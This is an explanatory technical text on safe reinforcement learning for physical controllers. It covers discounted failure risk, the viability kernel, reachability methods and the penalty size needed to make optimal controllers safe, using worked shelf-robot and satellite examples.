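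A low risk guarantees a long expected time to failure, but a high risk doesn't imply a short one. For example, a controller that fails on the first step half the time and otherwise never fails has a risk of 0.495 at γ = 0.99. The lower bound on its expected time to failure is 70 steps, but the true value is infinite.

The risk also limits the probability of failing by a given deadline. Every run that fails by step k contributes at least γ^k to the average, so

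P(T ≤ k) ≤ ρ / γ^k

For the controller with h = 0.001, the chance of failing within 100 steps is at most 0.090/0.366, or 25 per cent. The true figure is 9.5 per cent. The limit rises for later deadlines and reaches 100 per cent at about step 240, the same number as in Jensen's bound. Beyond that point, the risk alone isn't enough to rule out that every run has already failed.

### Three controllers, four rankings

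A designer who has to choose between random controllers could compare their discounted risk, their chance of ever failing, their chance of failing by a deadline or their expected time to failure. These measures can disagree completely. Consider three controllers at γ = 0.99:

- A always fails at step 500.
- B fails at step 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise never fails.
- C fails with probability 0.001 at every step.

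| Controller | Discounted risk | Chance of ever failing | Chance of failing within 100 steps | Expected time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0066 | 1 | 0 | 500 steps |
| B | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite |
| C | 0.090 | 1 | 0.095 | 1,000 steps |

Controller A has the lowest discounted risk and C the highest. The order is the same for the chance of failing within 100 steps. B has by far the lowest chance of ever failing, and A and C are tied. B also has the longest expected time to failure, followed by C and then A.

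The rankings differ because the measures give different weights to a failure at a given step. The chance of ever failing gives a weight of 1 to a failure at any step. The 100-step measure gives a weight of 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards, so it counts none of A's failures. Discounted risk lowers the weight gradually, to 0.0066 by step 500, so a guaranteed failure at that step counts for less than a 1 per cent chance of failing immediately. Late failures affect the expected time to failure most. C fails within 500 steps on 39 per cent of runs, but its longest runs last for thousands of steps and pull the average above A's.

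A small discounted risk like A's doesn't rule out a high risk at a particular moment. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction for a closely related quantity, the probability of surviving until a random clock stops. Constraining that probability controls survival averaged over the clock's possible stopping times but doesn't enforce safety at every step. A survives until the clock stops with probability 0.993, yet its probability of surviving past step 500 is 0.

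The ranking of the controllers also depends on the discount factor γ. A and B switch ranks at about γ = 0.991, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.992 makes B better than A. Above about 0.9975, C also ranks above A. At γ = 0.999, the risks are 0.606 for A, 0.010 for B and 0.500 for C, which gives the same ranking as expected time to failure.

The best controller depends on how long the machine has to run. If every shift lasts 300 steps and the machine starts afresh each time, A never fails, B fails on 1 per cent of shifts and C on 26 per cent. If shifts last 1,000 steps, A fails on all of them, B still fails on 1 per cent and C on 63 per cent. A discount factor of 0.99 suits a machine whose runs end at random after about 100 steps on average. Using it for a machine that works 1,000-step shifts leads to choosing A, which fails on every shift.

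## When the risk is exactly zero

Changing γ changes the ranking of controllers A, B and C, but none of them scores exactly 0 at any γ, because all three fail on some runs. Only a controller that never fails can score 0.

### The zero-risk lemma

*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, states as its first lemma that in a system without randomness, a controller u avoids the failure set forever from state x if and only if ρ(x, u) = 0. The proof follows from ρ = γ^T. If the controller fails, T is finite, so ρ is positive because γ is positive. If it never fails, the failure signal is 0 at every step, so the discounted sum is also 0.

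The lemma applies to one starting state at a time. A safe controller, such as the one that drives the robot to the dock, has a risk of 0 from every viable state, but its risk is above 0 if the robot starts in the air.

In a random system, the expected risk E[γ^T] is 0 if and only if the probability of ever failing is 0. If failure has a positive probability, then P(T = k) > 0 for some step k. That step adds γ^k·P(T = k) to the risk, and no other term is negative, so the risk is positive. If the probability of failure is 0, every term is 0. In continuous time, the probability of failing at any single moment may be 0, but if failure has a positive probability, so does failure by some deadline k, and the risk is at least exp(−k/τ)·P(T ≤ k).

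A failure can have probability 0 and still be possible. For example, if a robot falls only when the wind speed is exactly 5 metres per second, and the wind speed varies continuously, the robot's risk is 0 even though it could fall. With finitely many states, actions and outcomes, a risk of 0 means failure is impossible, because every possible run of k steps has a positive probability.

### Zero for every γ

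The proofs work for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the choice of discount factor doesn't affect which controllers have zero risk, though it can change every other risk value. A robot that drives off the ledge has a risk of 0.001 with γ = 0.1 and 0.970 with γ = 0.99, while a robot that drives to the dock has a risk of 0 with both. Massiani and colleagues point out that the lemma doesn't need discounting.

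A controller with a very small risk, by contrast, can still be certain to fail, as controller A showed. A controller that fails late enough will meet any positive cutoff. Rounding can even reduce its score to zero, as in Anderson's pole-balancing task. With γ = 0.9 and the usual 64-bit number format, this happens once T exceeds about 7,100 steps, or only 35 seconds for a flight controller at 200 updates a second.

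In a small system without randomness, a positive cutoff can identify controllers with zero risk. Suppose there are n states outside the failure set, not counting the dead-end state. A controller that returns to a state will repeat the same loop forever, so it never fails. A controller that fails therefore visits each of the n states at most once, so it fails within n steps and its risk is at least γ^n. The shelf example has six such states, so with γ = 0.9 any risk below 0.53 must be exactly 0.

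The cutoff quickly becomes too small to be useful as the number of states grows. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues use a grid of 401 by 301 states and γ = 0.6 for a satellite. The cutoff is then about 0.6^120,701, which has more than 26,000 zeros after the decimal point. In a random system there may be no cutoff, because the probability of failure can be arbitrarily small.

### The least achievable risk

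So far the question has been whether a given controller is safe. To find out whether a state is viable, take the lowest risk that any controller can achieve from it:

ρ*(x) = infimum over controllers u of ρ(x, u)

The infimum is the largest number that is no greater than any of the risks. Controllers can get arbitrarily close to it, but perhaps none reaches it. The least achievable risk satisfies the earlier one-step relation with a minimum over actions:

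ρ*(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))·γ·min over actions a of ρ*(f(x, a))

In the shelf example, ρ* equals the risk of the robot that drives to the dock, so the states with ρ* = 0 are exactly the viability kernel.

Every viable state has ρ* = 0, because some controller never fails from it. The converse needs an extra condition. In a system without randomness, postponing failure always lowers the risk, so ρ* from an unviable state is γ^T, where T is the longest time any controller can postpone failure. If T is at most N, ρ* is at least γ^N, which is positive. Massiani and colleagues assume that a single limit, T_f, holds for all unviable states. Then ρ* is 0 inside the kernel and at least γ^T_f outside it.

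They use this gap to find the satellite's kernel. With a reward of 0 everywhere and a penalty of 1 for failure, the value function is −ρ*, and any cutoff between −0.0054 and 0 separates the viable states from the unviable ones. A failure about ten steps away has a weight of 0.0054 at γ = 0.6. (Adding task rewards can shift the cutoff.)

The gap disappears if unviable states can take arbitrarily long to fail. For example, an uncontrolled pencil standing on its tip starts with a lean of x, which grows as x·exp(t), with t in seconds. If the pencil counts as fallen when its lean reaches 1, it falls after ln(1/x) seconds, so with τ = 1 second its risk is x. The risk is 0 only when the pencil is perfectly upright, so the zero-risk states are still the kernel. But a leaning pencil's risk can be arbitrarily close to 0, so no positive cutoff separates viable from unviable states.

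This is common in models where a small change in the state can change the velocity only by a proportionally small amount, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption conflicts with Lipschitz continuity, but argue that a time limit is closer to what people observe. For example, a standard pendulum model of walking predicts that some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps, but more detailed computations suggest that a walker who can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. Their other example is a honeybee that slows down in proportion to its height as it lands. In theory it never touches down, but a real bee does because its legs reach the ground first.

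### When failure can be postponed indefinitely

An unviable state can even have a least achievable risk of exactly 0. Suppose a robot stands one metre from a drop and has to choose a speed once, at the start. It can choose any speed above 0 and up to 1 metre per second, but it can't choose 0, and it can't change speed later. With τ = 10 seconds:

| Speed (m/s) | Time to failure (seconds) | Discounted risk |
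|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.000045 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Every available speed leads to a fall, so the starting state is unviable. But slower speeds bring the risk arbitrarily close to 0, so ρ* = 0 even though no controller achieves a risk of 0. This means that ρ* = 0 doesn't prove a state is viable. If the robot could also choose a speed of 0, it could stay put and achieve a risk of 0, so the state would be viable.

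Massiani and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an optimal controller exists. The assumption always holds with finitely many states and actions, because choosing the action that minimises the right-hand side of the one-step relation in every state gives a controller whose risk is ρ*. The states with ρ* = 0 are then exactly the viability kernel, even if the dynamics are random, provided "viable" means avoiding failure with probability 1.

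### Dynamic indicators

Other failure signals can also show whether the risk is exactly zero. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues define a general class of them, called dynamic indicators. A non-negative cost c(x, a) for taking action a in state x is a dynamic indicator if, from every viable state, its expected discounted sum is positive for controllers with a nonzero probability of failing and 0 for all others. Whether a cost qualifies doesn't depend on γ, because multiplying non-negative terms by positive weights doesn't change whether their sum is positive.

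The simplest dynamic indicator assigns 1 to any action that leads straight into the failure set. A robot that drives off the ledge from cell 1 therefore gets the 1 on the action just before impact, so its discounted total is 0.81. The designer could instead assign the 1 to driving off the ledge, which makes the total 1. Both versions give 0 to every robot that stays on the shelf.

The cost can also grow with the size of the violation, as in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Ganai, Gong and colleagues. They prove that the discounted sum of this cost is 0 exactly when the controller keeps the system safe forever.

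Some sensible-looking costs don't make the total 0 exactly when the robot never crashes. Assigning a positive cost to the ledge cell would give a positive total to a robot that stays there and never falls. A crash sensor that covers only half the floor gives a total of 0 to a robot that lands on the other half. Negative costs are also a problem because they could cancel the positive cost of a crash.

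Massiani and colleagues note that applying the penalty earlier can reduce how large it must be to make an optimal controller safe. But the designer then has to know which earlier actions make failure unavoidable, which requires some knowledge of the kernel.

### Noise without a limit

Many models of noise leave no state with zero risk. Suppose a robot is one metre from a drop, and each step adds a random jolt from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A normal distribution has no maximum, so a jolt of more than a metre towards the drop has a positive probability, about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Moving away from the drop reduces this probability but never to 0. The same is true of the robot in the Brownian motion example, whose risk exp(−kx) is positive at every distance x.

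The version of the lemma for random systems still holds, but it is no longer useful if no controller can avoid failure with probability 1 from any state. The viability kernel is then empty, so every controller counts as safe because there are no viable states from which it could fail. Ganai and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no definition of safety is impractical in such systems. Instead, they estimate for each state the probability that the safest controller will eventually violate the constraint. The higher this probability, the less weight their method gives to the task return and the more it gives to reducing violations.

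Another option is to limit the noise. The invariance kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbances do within that limit. Suppose a gust can push the robot up to one cell towards the ledge after each move. A robot that always drives towards the dock stays on the shelf, so all four cells belong to the invariance kernel. If gusts can push it two cells, three in a row can send it from the dock over the ledge, so the invariance kernel is empty. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to systems with a non-empty invariance kernel. When the kernel is empty, they recommend limiting the risk instead of requiring it to be 0.

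When the real noise has no limit, the designer has to assume one and accept the risk that the noise will exceed it. Suppose a controller can handle every jolt of up to five standard deviations. A larger jolt towards the drop has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million at each step. If the jolts are independent, the formula for a constant chance of failure gives a discounted risk of at most 0.00003 at γ = 0.99. Over a million steps, though, the probability of at least one such jolt is about 25 per cent. A flight controller that updates 200 times a second takes a million steps in 83 minutes.

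Finite-horizon viability limits the time instead. Without noise, a state qualifies if some controller can avoid failure for the next N steps. For N = 1, the four shelf cells and the upper air cell qualify. For N = 2, only the shelf cells qualify, and they form the true kernel. In general, the horizon has to be at least as long as the longest time a controller can postpone failure from an unviable state. With unlimited noise, even one step may carry some risk, so the designer also has to set a minimum probability of surviving the N steps.

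### The mirror image: discounted safe arrival

Zero risk is hard to confirm by experiment, because a run without a failure may have been too short. Yun and colleagues use a score that a finite run can confirm. They choose a small base set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever, and score other controllers on reaching it. In a system without randomness, a controller that reaches the base set after N steps without failing first scores β^N, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A controller that fails first, or never arrives, scores 0.

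The best achievable score from state x is β^d(x), where d(x) is the fewest steps in which any controller can arrive safely. For every β, this score is positive exactly when safe arrival is possible. With the dock as the base set and β = 0.9, the best scores are 1 in the dock, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2, 0.729 at the ledge and 0 in the air.

If safe arrival is possible, some controller achieves it in the fewest steps, because any nonempty set of whole numbers has a smallest member. So the problem of the robot that can't choose a speed of 0 doesn't arise here. But the time to failure may have no maximum, which is why controllers can sometimes bring the risk arbitrarily close to 0 without any of them reaching it.

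A positive arrival score proves that a state is viable, but a score of 0 doesn't prove that it isn't. For example, a robot that parks at the ledge has an arrival score and a failure risk of 0. Even the best score can be 0 in a viable state. In the pendulum model of walking, there are states in which a walker can stay upright forever but can never stop, so the best score in those states is 0 if the base set is standing still.

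Yun and colleagues tested how much of the viable set safe arrival can miss, using a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane. Their base set was a region around the centre of the lane at 5 metres per second. In one cross-section of the state space, their learned controller safely reached this region from 98.18 per cent of the viable set computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

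Hamilton-Jacobi reachability measures how close a system comes to failure instead of how soon it fails. Let d(x) now be the signed distance from state x to the failure set, which is positive outside the set and negative inside. The value of a state is the best closest approach that any controller can achieve:

V(x) = supremum over controllers u of the infimum over times t of d(x(t))

The supremum, the counterpart of the infimum, is the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. Some controller can keep the system away from failure if V(x) is positive, but every controller fails if V(x) is negative.

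We compare four controllers for the shelf robot, starting in cell 2. We set γ = 0.9 and count the distance to the floor in cells along the robot's path. The last controller needs a step counter in its state.

| Controller | Discounted risk | Smallest distance to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to the dock | 0 | 4 |
| Parks at the ledge | 0 | 3 |
| Drives straight off the ledge | 0.656 | 0 |
| Waits 20 steps, then drives off | 0.080 | 0 |

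Both measures identify the two safe controllers. The discounted risk is 0 for both, but the distance also shows which one stays further from danger. For the two controllers that fail, only the discounted risk shows which fails sooner.

The discounted risk and the smallest distance to the failure set can disagree if a system approaches the set forever without reaching it. If the ground were the failure set, the idealised honeybee would have a discounted risk of 0 because it never touches down, but its smallest distance to the ground would also be 0.

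*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes a version that records the worst violation along a trajectory instead of the smallest distance. This value is 0 if the system never enters the failure set. The definition also includes worst-case disturbances, so it can identify the states from which a controller can withstand any disturbance within a given limit. The traditional method solves an equation on a grid of states, and the survey reports practical use on systems with at most six dimensions. Newer methods can handle larger systems because they learn the value function from data.

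Distances can be harder to learn from than failure signals. Ganai and colleagues point out that if a controller reduces some violations but not the worst one, the worst-violation score doesn't change at times before the worst violation, so the learning algorithm gets no signal of progress. A discounted sum of costs reflects the improvement. Yun and colleagues add that methods that learn to reach a target while avoiding failure can be sensitive to how the designer scales and shapes the distance function. The designer doesn't have to make these choices for a failure signal of 0 or 1.

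## How large a penalty on risk must be

A controller with zero risk can still be useless, like a robot that parks at the ledge forever. To find a controller that is both safe and good at its task, a designer can multiply the risk by a penalty p, subtract it from the return, and look for the controller that maximises

G(x, u) − p·ρ(x, u)

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues ask how large the penalty on risk must be for every optimal controller to be safe and to have the highest return of all safe controllers. The second property follows from the first. A safe controller has a risk of 0 from every viable state, so its score with the penalty equals its return, and no safe controller can have a higher return than an optimal controller that is safe. Their answer covers systems without randomness, and noise or random controllers can change it.

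### The upper envelope

For a given controller and starting state, G and ρ are fixed, so plotting G − pρ against p gives a straight line with slope −ρ. The line is flat for a safe controller because its ρ is 0.

Take the hurried shelf robot, which receives −1 for each step on the shelf outside the dock and 0 everywhere else. From the ledge, driving to the dock has a return of −2.71 and a risk of 0. Driving off has a return of −1 and a risk of 0.729. (Parking has a return of −10, so it is never the best choice.)

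| Penalty p | Drives to the dock | Drives off the ledge | V_p at the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.71 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −2.71 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 2 | −2.71 | −2.46 | −2.46 |
| 3 | −2.71 | −3.19 | −2.71 |
| 10 | −2.71 | −8.29 | −2.71 |

At each value of p, V_p equals the highest of the lines (their upper envelope). It falls until the lines cross at p = 1.71/0.729 ≈ 2.35, then stays flat. A penalty of 10 therefore produces the same controller and return as a penalty of 3.

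With more controllers to choose from, the envelope can have more pieces. Suppose the ledge also had a slow chute that takes the robot to the floor at step 12 instead of step 3, with a return of −1.5. The chute's risk is 0.9¹² = 0.282. Driving off is now best up to p = 1.12, the chute is best from there to p = 4.28, and the dock is best above that. Although the chute has a lower return than driving off, a larger penalty is needed to make the dock the better choice, because the chute's failure comes later and is discounted more.

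In general, an unsafe controller scores lower than the best safe controller once the penalty p exceeds the unsafe controller's extra return divided by its risk. The threshold for p is the largest such ratio over all unsafe controllers and all viable starting states.

### Comparing values at the edge of the kernel

A controller can make its risk as small as it likes by waiting before it fails, but this does not make the ratio unbounded, because waiting also discounts the gain from leaving the viability kernel. If the robot first waits at the ledge for 20 steps, both the later gain and the risk shrink by a factor of 0.9²⁰. The two should therefore be compared at the moment the system leaves the kernel.

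The first theorem of Massiani and colleagues makes this comparison. Let V(x) be the best return that a safe controller can achieve from a viable state x, and let V_min be its lowest value, or more precisely its infimum, over the kernel. In continuous time, every optimal controller is safe if

supremum of V_p over unviable states < V_min

The condition requires even the best unviable state to be worth less than the worst viable one. This is enough because a controller that eventually leaves the kernel can't be optimal. A second controller could copy it until just before it leaves and then behave safely. Both collect the same rewards up to that point, but afterwards the second collects at least V_min and the first collects less.

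In discrete time, the action that leaves the kernel earns a reward of its own, so the condition needs two more symbols. R_out is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead to a viable state, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that keeps the system in the kernel. The condition becomes

R_out + γ·(supremum of V_p over unviable states) < R_in + γ·V_min

Massiani and colleagues call both versions the zeroth-order condition because they compare values directly, without using derivatives.

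The next step is to show that a large enough penalty satisfies the condition. Here the uniform limit T_f on the time to failure from unviable states becomes essential. Let R_U be the highest reward available in any unviable state. In continuous time, a system that is bound to fail can earn at most R_U per second for T_f seconds, and its risk is at least exp(−T_f/τ). This gives

V_p(x) ≤ R_U·τ·(1 − exp(−T_f/τ)) − p·exp(−T_f/τ)

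for every unviable state x. The right-hand side falls without limit as p grows, while V_min doesn't depend on p. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold in their second theorem:

p* = (R_U·τ − V_min)·exp(T_f/τ) − R_U·τ

The discrete version is

p* = [R_U·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T_f

Any penalty above p* makes every optimal controller safe. A smaller penalty may also work, because the proof compares the best unviable state with the worst viable state even if the system can never choose between them. In the discrete shelf example without the chute, T_f is 2, R_U and R_out are 0, R_in is −1 and V_min is −2.71, so the formula gives 4.72. The smallest penalty that works is 2.35. The gap arises partly because a robot at the ledge chooses between falling and moving to cell 2, which is worth −1.9, whereas the formula uses −2.71.

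The continuous formula needs a correction when all rewards in unviable states are negative. Its bound on V_p assumes that a system in an unviable state does best by postponing failure, which is true only if p is at least −R_U·τ. Suppose τ and T_f are both 1 second, R_U is −5 and V_min is −1. The formula then gives a negative threshold, which would allow p to be 0. With no penalty, a state just before impact is worth almost 0, so a system that could fail immediately from a viable state worth −1 would do so. To prevent this, p must also exceed −V_min, which is 1 here.

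The theorem also assumes that nothing happens after failure. Massiani and colleagues remark that a higher threshold still works if the machine can keep earning rewards after failing. If it can earn up to R_U per second, the last term of the continuous formula disappears, which raises p* by R_U·τ.

### Exact penalties

In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if some finite weight recovers the solution of the constrained problem. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues restate their earlier result as the claim that discounted risk is an exact penalty function.

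Many natural penalties are not exact. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of a violation, typically need an infinite weight to prevent violations entirely. Suppose exceeding a force limit by d raises a robot arm's return by d. With a penalty of p·d², the best choice is d = 1/(2p), which shrinks as p grows but never reaches 0. With a penalty of p·d, any p above 1 keeps the arm within its limit.

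*Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (2019) studies limits that a system must respect at every moment. For linear systems with convex limits, a penalty on the largest violation is exact if the system can satisfy the limits with room to spare. A penalty on the accumulated violation needs stronger assumptions, because a small, brief violation adds very little to the total.

The failure signal is 1 however severe the failure is. Its discounted value can be small only if the failure happens after a long delay, and T_f limits that delay.

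### The shelf in continuous time

The factor exp(T_f/τ) compensates for discounting. When the system leaves the kernel, a penalty that will arrive T_f seconds later has a weight of only exp(−T_f/τ), so it must be larger by the inverse factor. If a crash of the drone in the earlier example becomes unavoidable 5 seconds before impact, γ = 0.99 gives a factor of 1.65 for the planner but about 23,000 for the flight controller.

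Massiani and colleagues work out the original shelf example, in which the robot moves continuously and the fall is rewarding. The shelf has length L and the robot drives at speed v. It earns −1 per second on the shelf, +1 per second while it falls, and 0 once it reaches the far end or the floor. A fall takes T_f seconds. From the ledge, the robot can drive to the far end in L/v seconds, which gives a return of −τ·(1 − exp(−L/(vτ))), or it can fall, which gives τ·(1 − exp(−T_f/τ)) minus the discounted penalty. Driving is better if p exceeds

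p* = τ·(2 − exp(−L/(vτ)))·exp(T_f/τ) − τ

This equals the threshold from the second theorem, so in this example the general formula gives the smallest penalty that works. With L = 1 metre and v = 0.2 metres per second, the drive takes 5 seconds.

| τ (seconds) | T_f (seconds) | Gain from falling, before the penalty | exp(T_f/τ) | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 | 7.39 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.63 | 2.72 | 4.4 |
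| 1.5 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.28 | 1.40 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.87 | 1.01 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.94 | 20.1 | 39 |

The gain from falling is the reward for the fall plus the driving cost the robot avoids. Multiplying this gain by the exponential factor gives p*.

With T_f fixed at 1 second, p* first falls and then rises as τ grows. When τ is small, discounting over the fall removes most of the penalty's weight. Increasing τ quickly restores that weight, but it also gives more weight to the 5-second drive, which increases what the robot gains by falling. The second effect is stronger when τ is above about 1.5 seconds. As discounting disappears, the drive contributes −5 to the return and the fall contributes +1 before the penalty, so p* approaches 6.

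p* would have no such ceiling if the robot were still penalized at the far end. A robot that received a reward of −1 per second forever would have V_min = −τ, and p* would grow roughly in proportion to τ. Increasing τ therefore doesn't always fix a penalty that is too weak. T_f has a simpler effect. At τ = 1 second, lengthening the fall from 1 second to 3 raises p* from 4.4 to 39, and lengthening it to 5 seconds raises p* to about 295.

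If the penalty is slightly too small, the robot fails only from some starting positions. According to the value function for τ = 1 and T_f = 1, the optimal robot with no penalty drives off if it starts within 55 centimetres of the ledge. That distance falls to 49 centimetres with p = 2, 32 centimetres with p = 4, and 7 centimetres with p = 4.4. Testing the p = 4.4 controller only from the middle of the shelf would not reveal these failures.

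### The satellite

The shelf has an exact solution, but Massiani and colleagues also compute thresholds for a model satellite with more complicated dynamics. The satellite's state is its distance from a planet and its speed towards or away from the planet. Gravity pulls it inward with a strength of 10 divided by the squared distance, an outward force grows with distance, and a thruster can push in either direction with a strength of up to 1. Gravity and the outward force balance at a distance of 10. The satellite fails if its distance falls to 1, where it crashes, or rises to 15, where it loses radio contact.

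On the 401-by-301 grid, with γ = 0.6 and steps of 1 second, they apply the Bellman recursion until the values settle. The smallest sufficient penalty, rounded to a whole number where one is needed, depends heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the balance point with zero speed, 0 elsewhere | any positive penalty |
| 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, 0 elsewhere | 111 |
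| −1 when the speed is 2 or more in either direction, and minus the squared thrust at all times | 136 |

The first reward is safe even without a penalty, because the satellite can reach the balance point from every viable state. A positive penalty gives every unviable state a negative value, which separates these states from the viable ones.

The second reward does not depend on speed. At a distance of 11, a satellite moving outwards faster than about 2.7 can't stop before 15, even at full thrust, but it still earns 1 as it passes. The third reward is a problem inside the kernel because a fast satellite is penalized for its speed and for the thrust that slows it down, whereas a crashed satellite receives no penalty.

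With γ = 0.6, later failures are heavily discounted. The slowest unavoidable failures have a weight of about 0.0054 when the satellite leaves the kernel, which reduces a penalty of 111 to about 0.6, while the reward of 1 can add up to 2.5 over time. The raw size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects the controller's choice.

### What this means for reward design

The formula for p* contains the highest reward outside the kernel and the lowest value inside it. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it therefore never raise p*, and can lower it. Massiani and colleagues call these rewards benign. If a designer uses only benign rewards, any positive penalty is enough. The satellite needed penalties above 100 because of the other two kinds, positive rewards outside the kernel and negative rewards inside it.

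Designers seldom know the kernel, but they may know some states that are certainly inside or outside it. In the satellite example, restricting the position reward to low speeds would remove much of the reward for passing through on the way to a failure. A penalty on speed is harder to fix, because a safe controller must slow down from high speeds.

Another remedy is a survival bonus of b for every step before failure. As with the positive version of pole balancing, the discounted total is b·(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). Adding this to the penalised objective gives

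G − (p + b/(1 − γ))·ρ + b/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same for every controller, so the bonus is equivalent to increasing the penalty by b/(1 − γ). For the hurried shelf robot at γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.235 per step equals a penalty of 2.35. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step equals a penalty of 100. A designer who removes such a bonus from a standard robot benchmark may remove most of the protection against failure without noticing.

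Signalling failure earlier reduces the exponential factor. If the continuous shelf robot receives the penalty when it crosses the ledge instead of when it hits the floor, the penalty only has to exceed the gain from falling. At τ = 1 second, this lowers the threshold from 4.4 to 1.63 for a 1-second fall and from 39 to 1.94 for a 3-second fall. Massiani and colleagues connect this with the engineering advice to "fail fast", and recommend penalising the earlier of two unviable states when one leads to the other. For a walking robot, that could mean penalising a lean from which it can't recover instead of waiting for it to hit the ground. But if the designer sets the limit on leaning too cautiously, the penalty also rules out movements from which the robot could have recovered.

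An enormous penalty would in theory avoid all this, since V_p is flat above the threshold, but it makes the values hard to approximate, and learning programs usually rely on approximations, often neural networks. With τ = 1, T_f = 1 and a penalty of a million, the value on the continuous shelf would drop from about −1 at the ledge to about −368,000 just beyond it. A smooth approximation can't follow that drop closely, and errors that are tiny compared with 368,000 can hide all the differences between good and bad driving on the shelf.

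*Safe Value Functions* warns that large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical trouble, and predicts that the smallest sufficient penalty will work best. According to *CSPO*, large penalties can also make the updates in deep reinforcement learning noisier and the controller too cautious. Massiani and colleagues also note that their proof does not hold when the values are approximate. When one network represents both the shelf and the air, changing the values in the air can also change the values on the shelf.

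### Recovering the kernel from the values

Once the zeroth-order condition holds, the value function also determines the viability kernel. In continuous time, for any cutoff α above the highest value of an unviable state and no higher than V_min, the viable states are exactly those with V_p(x) ≥ α.

With a penalty of 10 and both τ and T_f equal to 1 second, every viable state on the continuous shelf has a value of at least −0.99, and every unviable state has a value of at most −3.05. Any cutoff between these values recovers the whole shelf. Raising the penalty widens the range of usable cutoffs because it lowers only the values of states in the air. A cutoff of 0 would recover only the far end, because the robot has to drive from everywhere else, which makes those values negative.

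In discrete time, the zeroth-order condition separates actions instead of states. An action keeps the system in the kernel if its reward plus γ times the value of the next state is at least the cutoff. A somewhat larger penalty lets us compare state values directly again.

Which cutoffs work depends on the reward. If all rewards are non-negative, a cutoff of 0 works once the penalty is large enough to make the value of every unviable state negative, which may take more than p*. For the satellite with the cost on speed and a penalty of 136, only cutoffs between −4.54 and −4.53 work. A designer who didn't know the kernel would be unlikely to guess that range, and a cutoff of 0 would select only part of the kernel.

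A robot may be unable to stay within the set of viable states whose values are above a cutoff. Suppose a state is worth 10 because the robot can collect a single reward of 10 there, and every viable state it can reach afterwards is worth 0. A cutoff of 5 includes the first state, but the robot has to leave the set on the next step, although it is in no danger.

Control barrier functions are designed to avoid this problem. A control barrier function h is smooth, non-negative on a chosen set of states and negative outside it. At every point on the set's boundary, some action must keep h from decreasing, and outside the set h must increase along trajectories. A program can then run any task controller and override only actions that would make h negative. Finding such a function is difficult because the designer must first choose a set in which the system can stay.

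Massiani and colleagues prove that a value function can supply one. In continuous time, under the zeroth-order condition, V_p − α is a control barrier function for the viability kernel if three further conditions hold:

- V_p changes smoothly inside the kernel.
- The kernel is closed and bounded.
- The slope of V_p is not zero anywhere on the kernel's boundary.

The shelf meets all three conditions. Its value rises steadily from the ledge to the far end, so a robot at the ledge can increase V_p − α by driving inwards. A cutoff above V_min selects a smaller set, which the system may be unable to stay in, so the result then needs stronger assumptions. Engineers usually choose such smaller sets for caution, whereas this construction gives the largest set in which the system can remain safe.

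### Setting the penalty without knowing the kernel

To use either formula for p*, a designer has to know V_min, and therefore which states are viable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a bound that needs less information. It assumes that after an unsafe action, failure follows within H* steps whatever the controller does. Its example is a car approaching a pedestrian, for which H* is at most the number of steps the car needs to stop.

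In their version, the system stays in the failure state and pays a cost C at every step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, safe actions are always better than unsafe ones when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The proof compares an unsafe action, which earns at most r_max for H* steps and then −C forever, with a safe controller, which earns at least r_min forever.

This bound agrees with the discrete formula for p* in the worst case. T_f is counted from the first unviable state and H* from the action that leads there, so H* = T_f + 1. A penalty of C at every step from failure onwards, discounted to the moment of failure, adds up to C/(1 − γ). Massiani and colleagues still give the system an ordinary reward on the step at which it fails, so p corresponds to C/(1 − γ) + r_max. Replacing every reward in the formula for p* with its extreme value then gives exactly Thomas and colleagues'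 bound.

For the discrete shelf example, the different bounds show how much information about the system is worth:

| What the designer knows | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| The reward range and the longest delay before failure | 13.7 |
| Also the lowest value of a viable state | 4.72 |
| The values of all states | 2.35 |

The first figure corresponds to C = 1.37 per step. It is almost six times as large as necessary because it allows for a safe controller that loses 1 per step forever, while the real robot's losses can stop when it reaches the dock.

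The required penalty C grows increasingly fast as the horizon gets longer. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 for a horizon of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and 151 for 500 steps. A designer who assumes 10 steps when the true horizon is 100 will choose a penalty far below the level needed for the guarantee.

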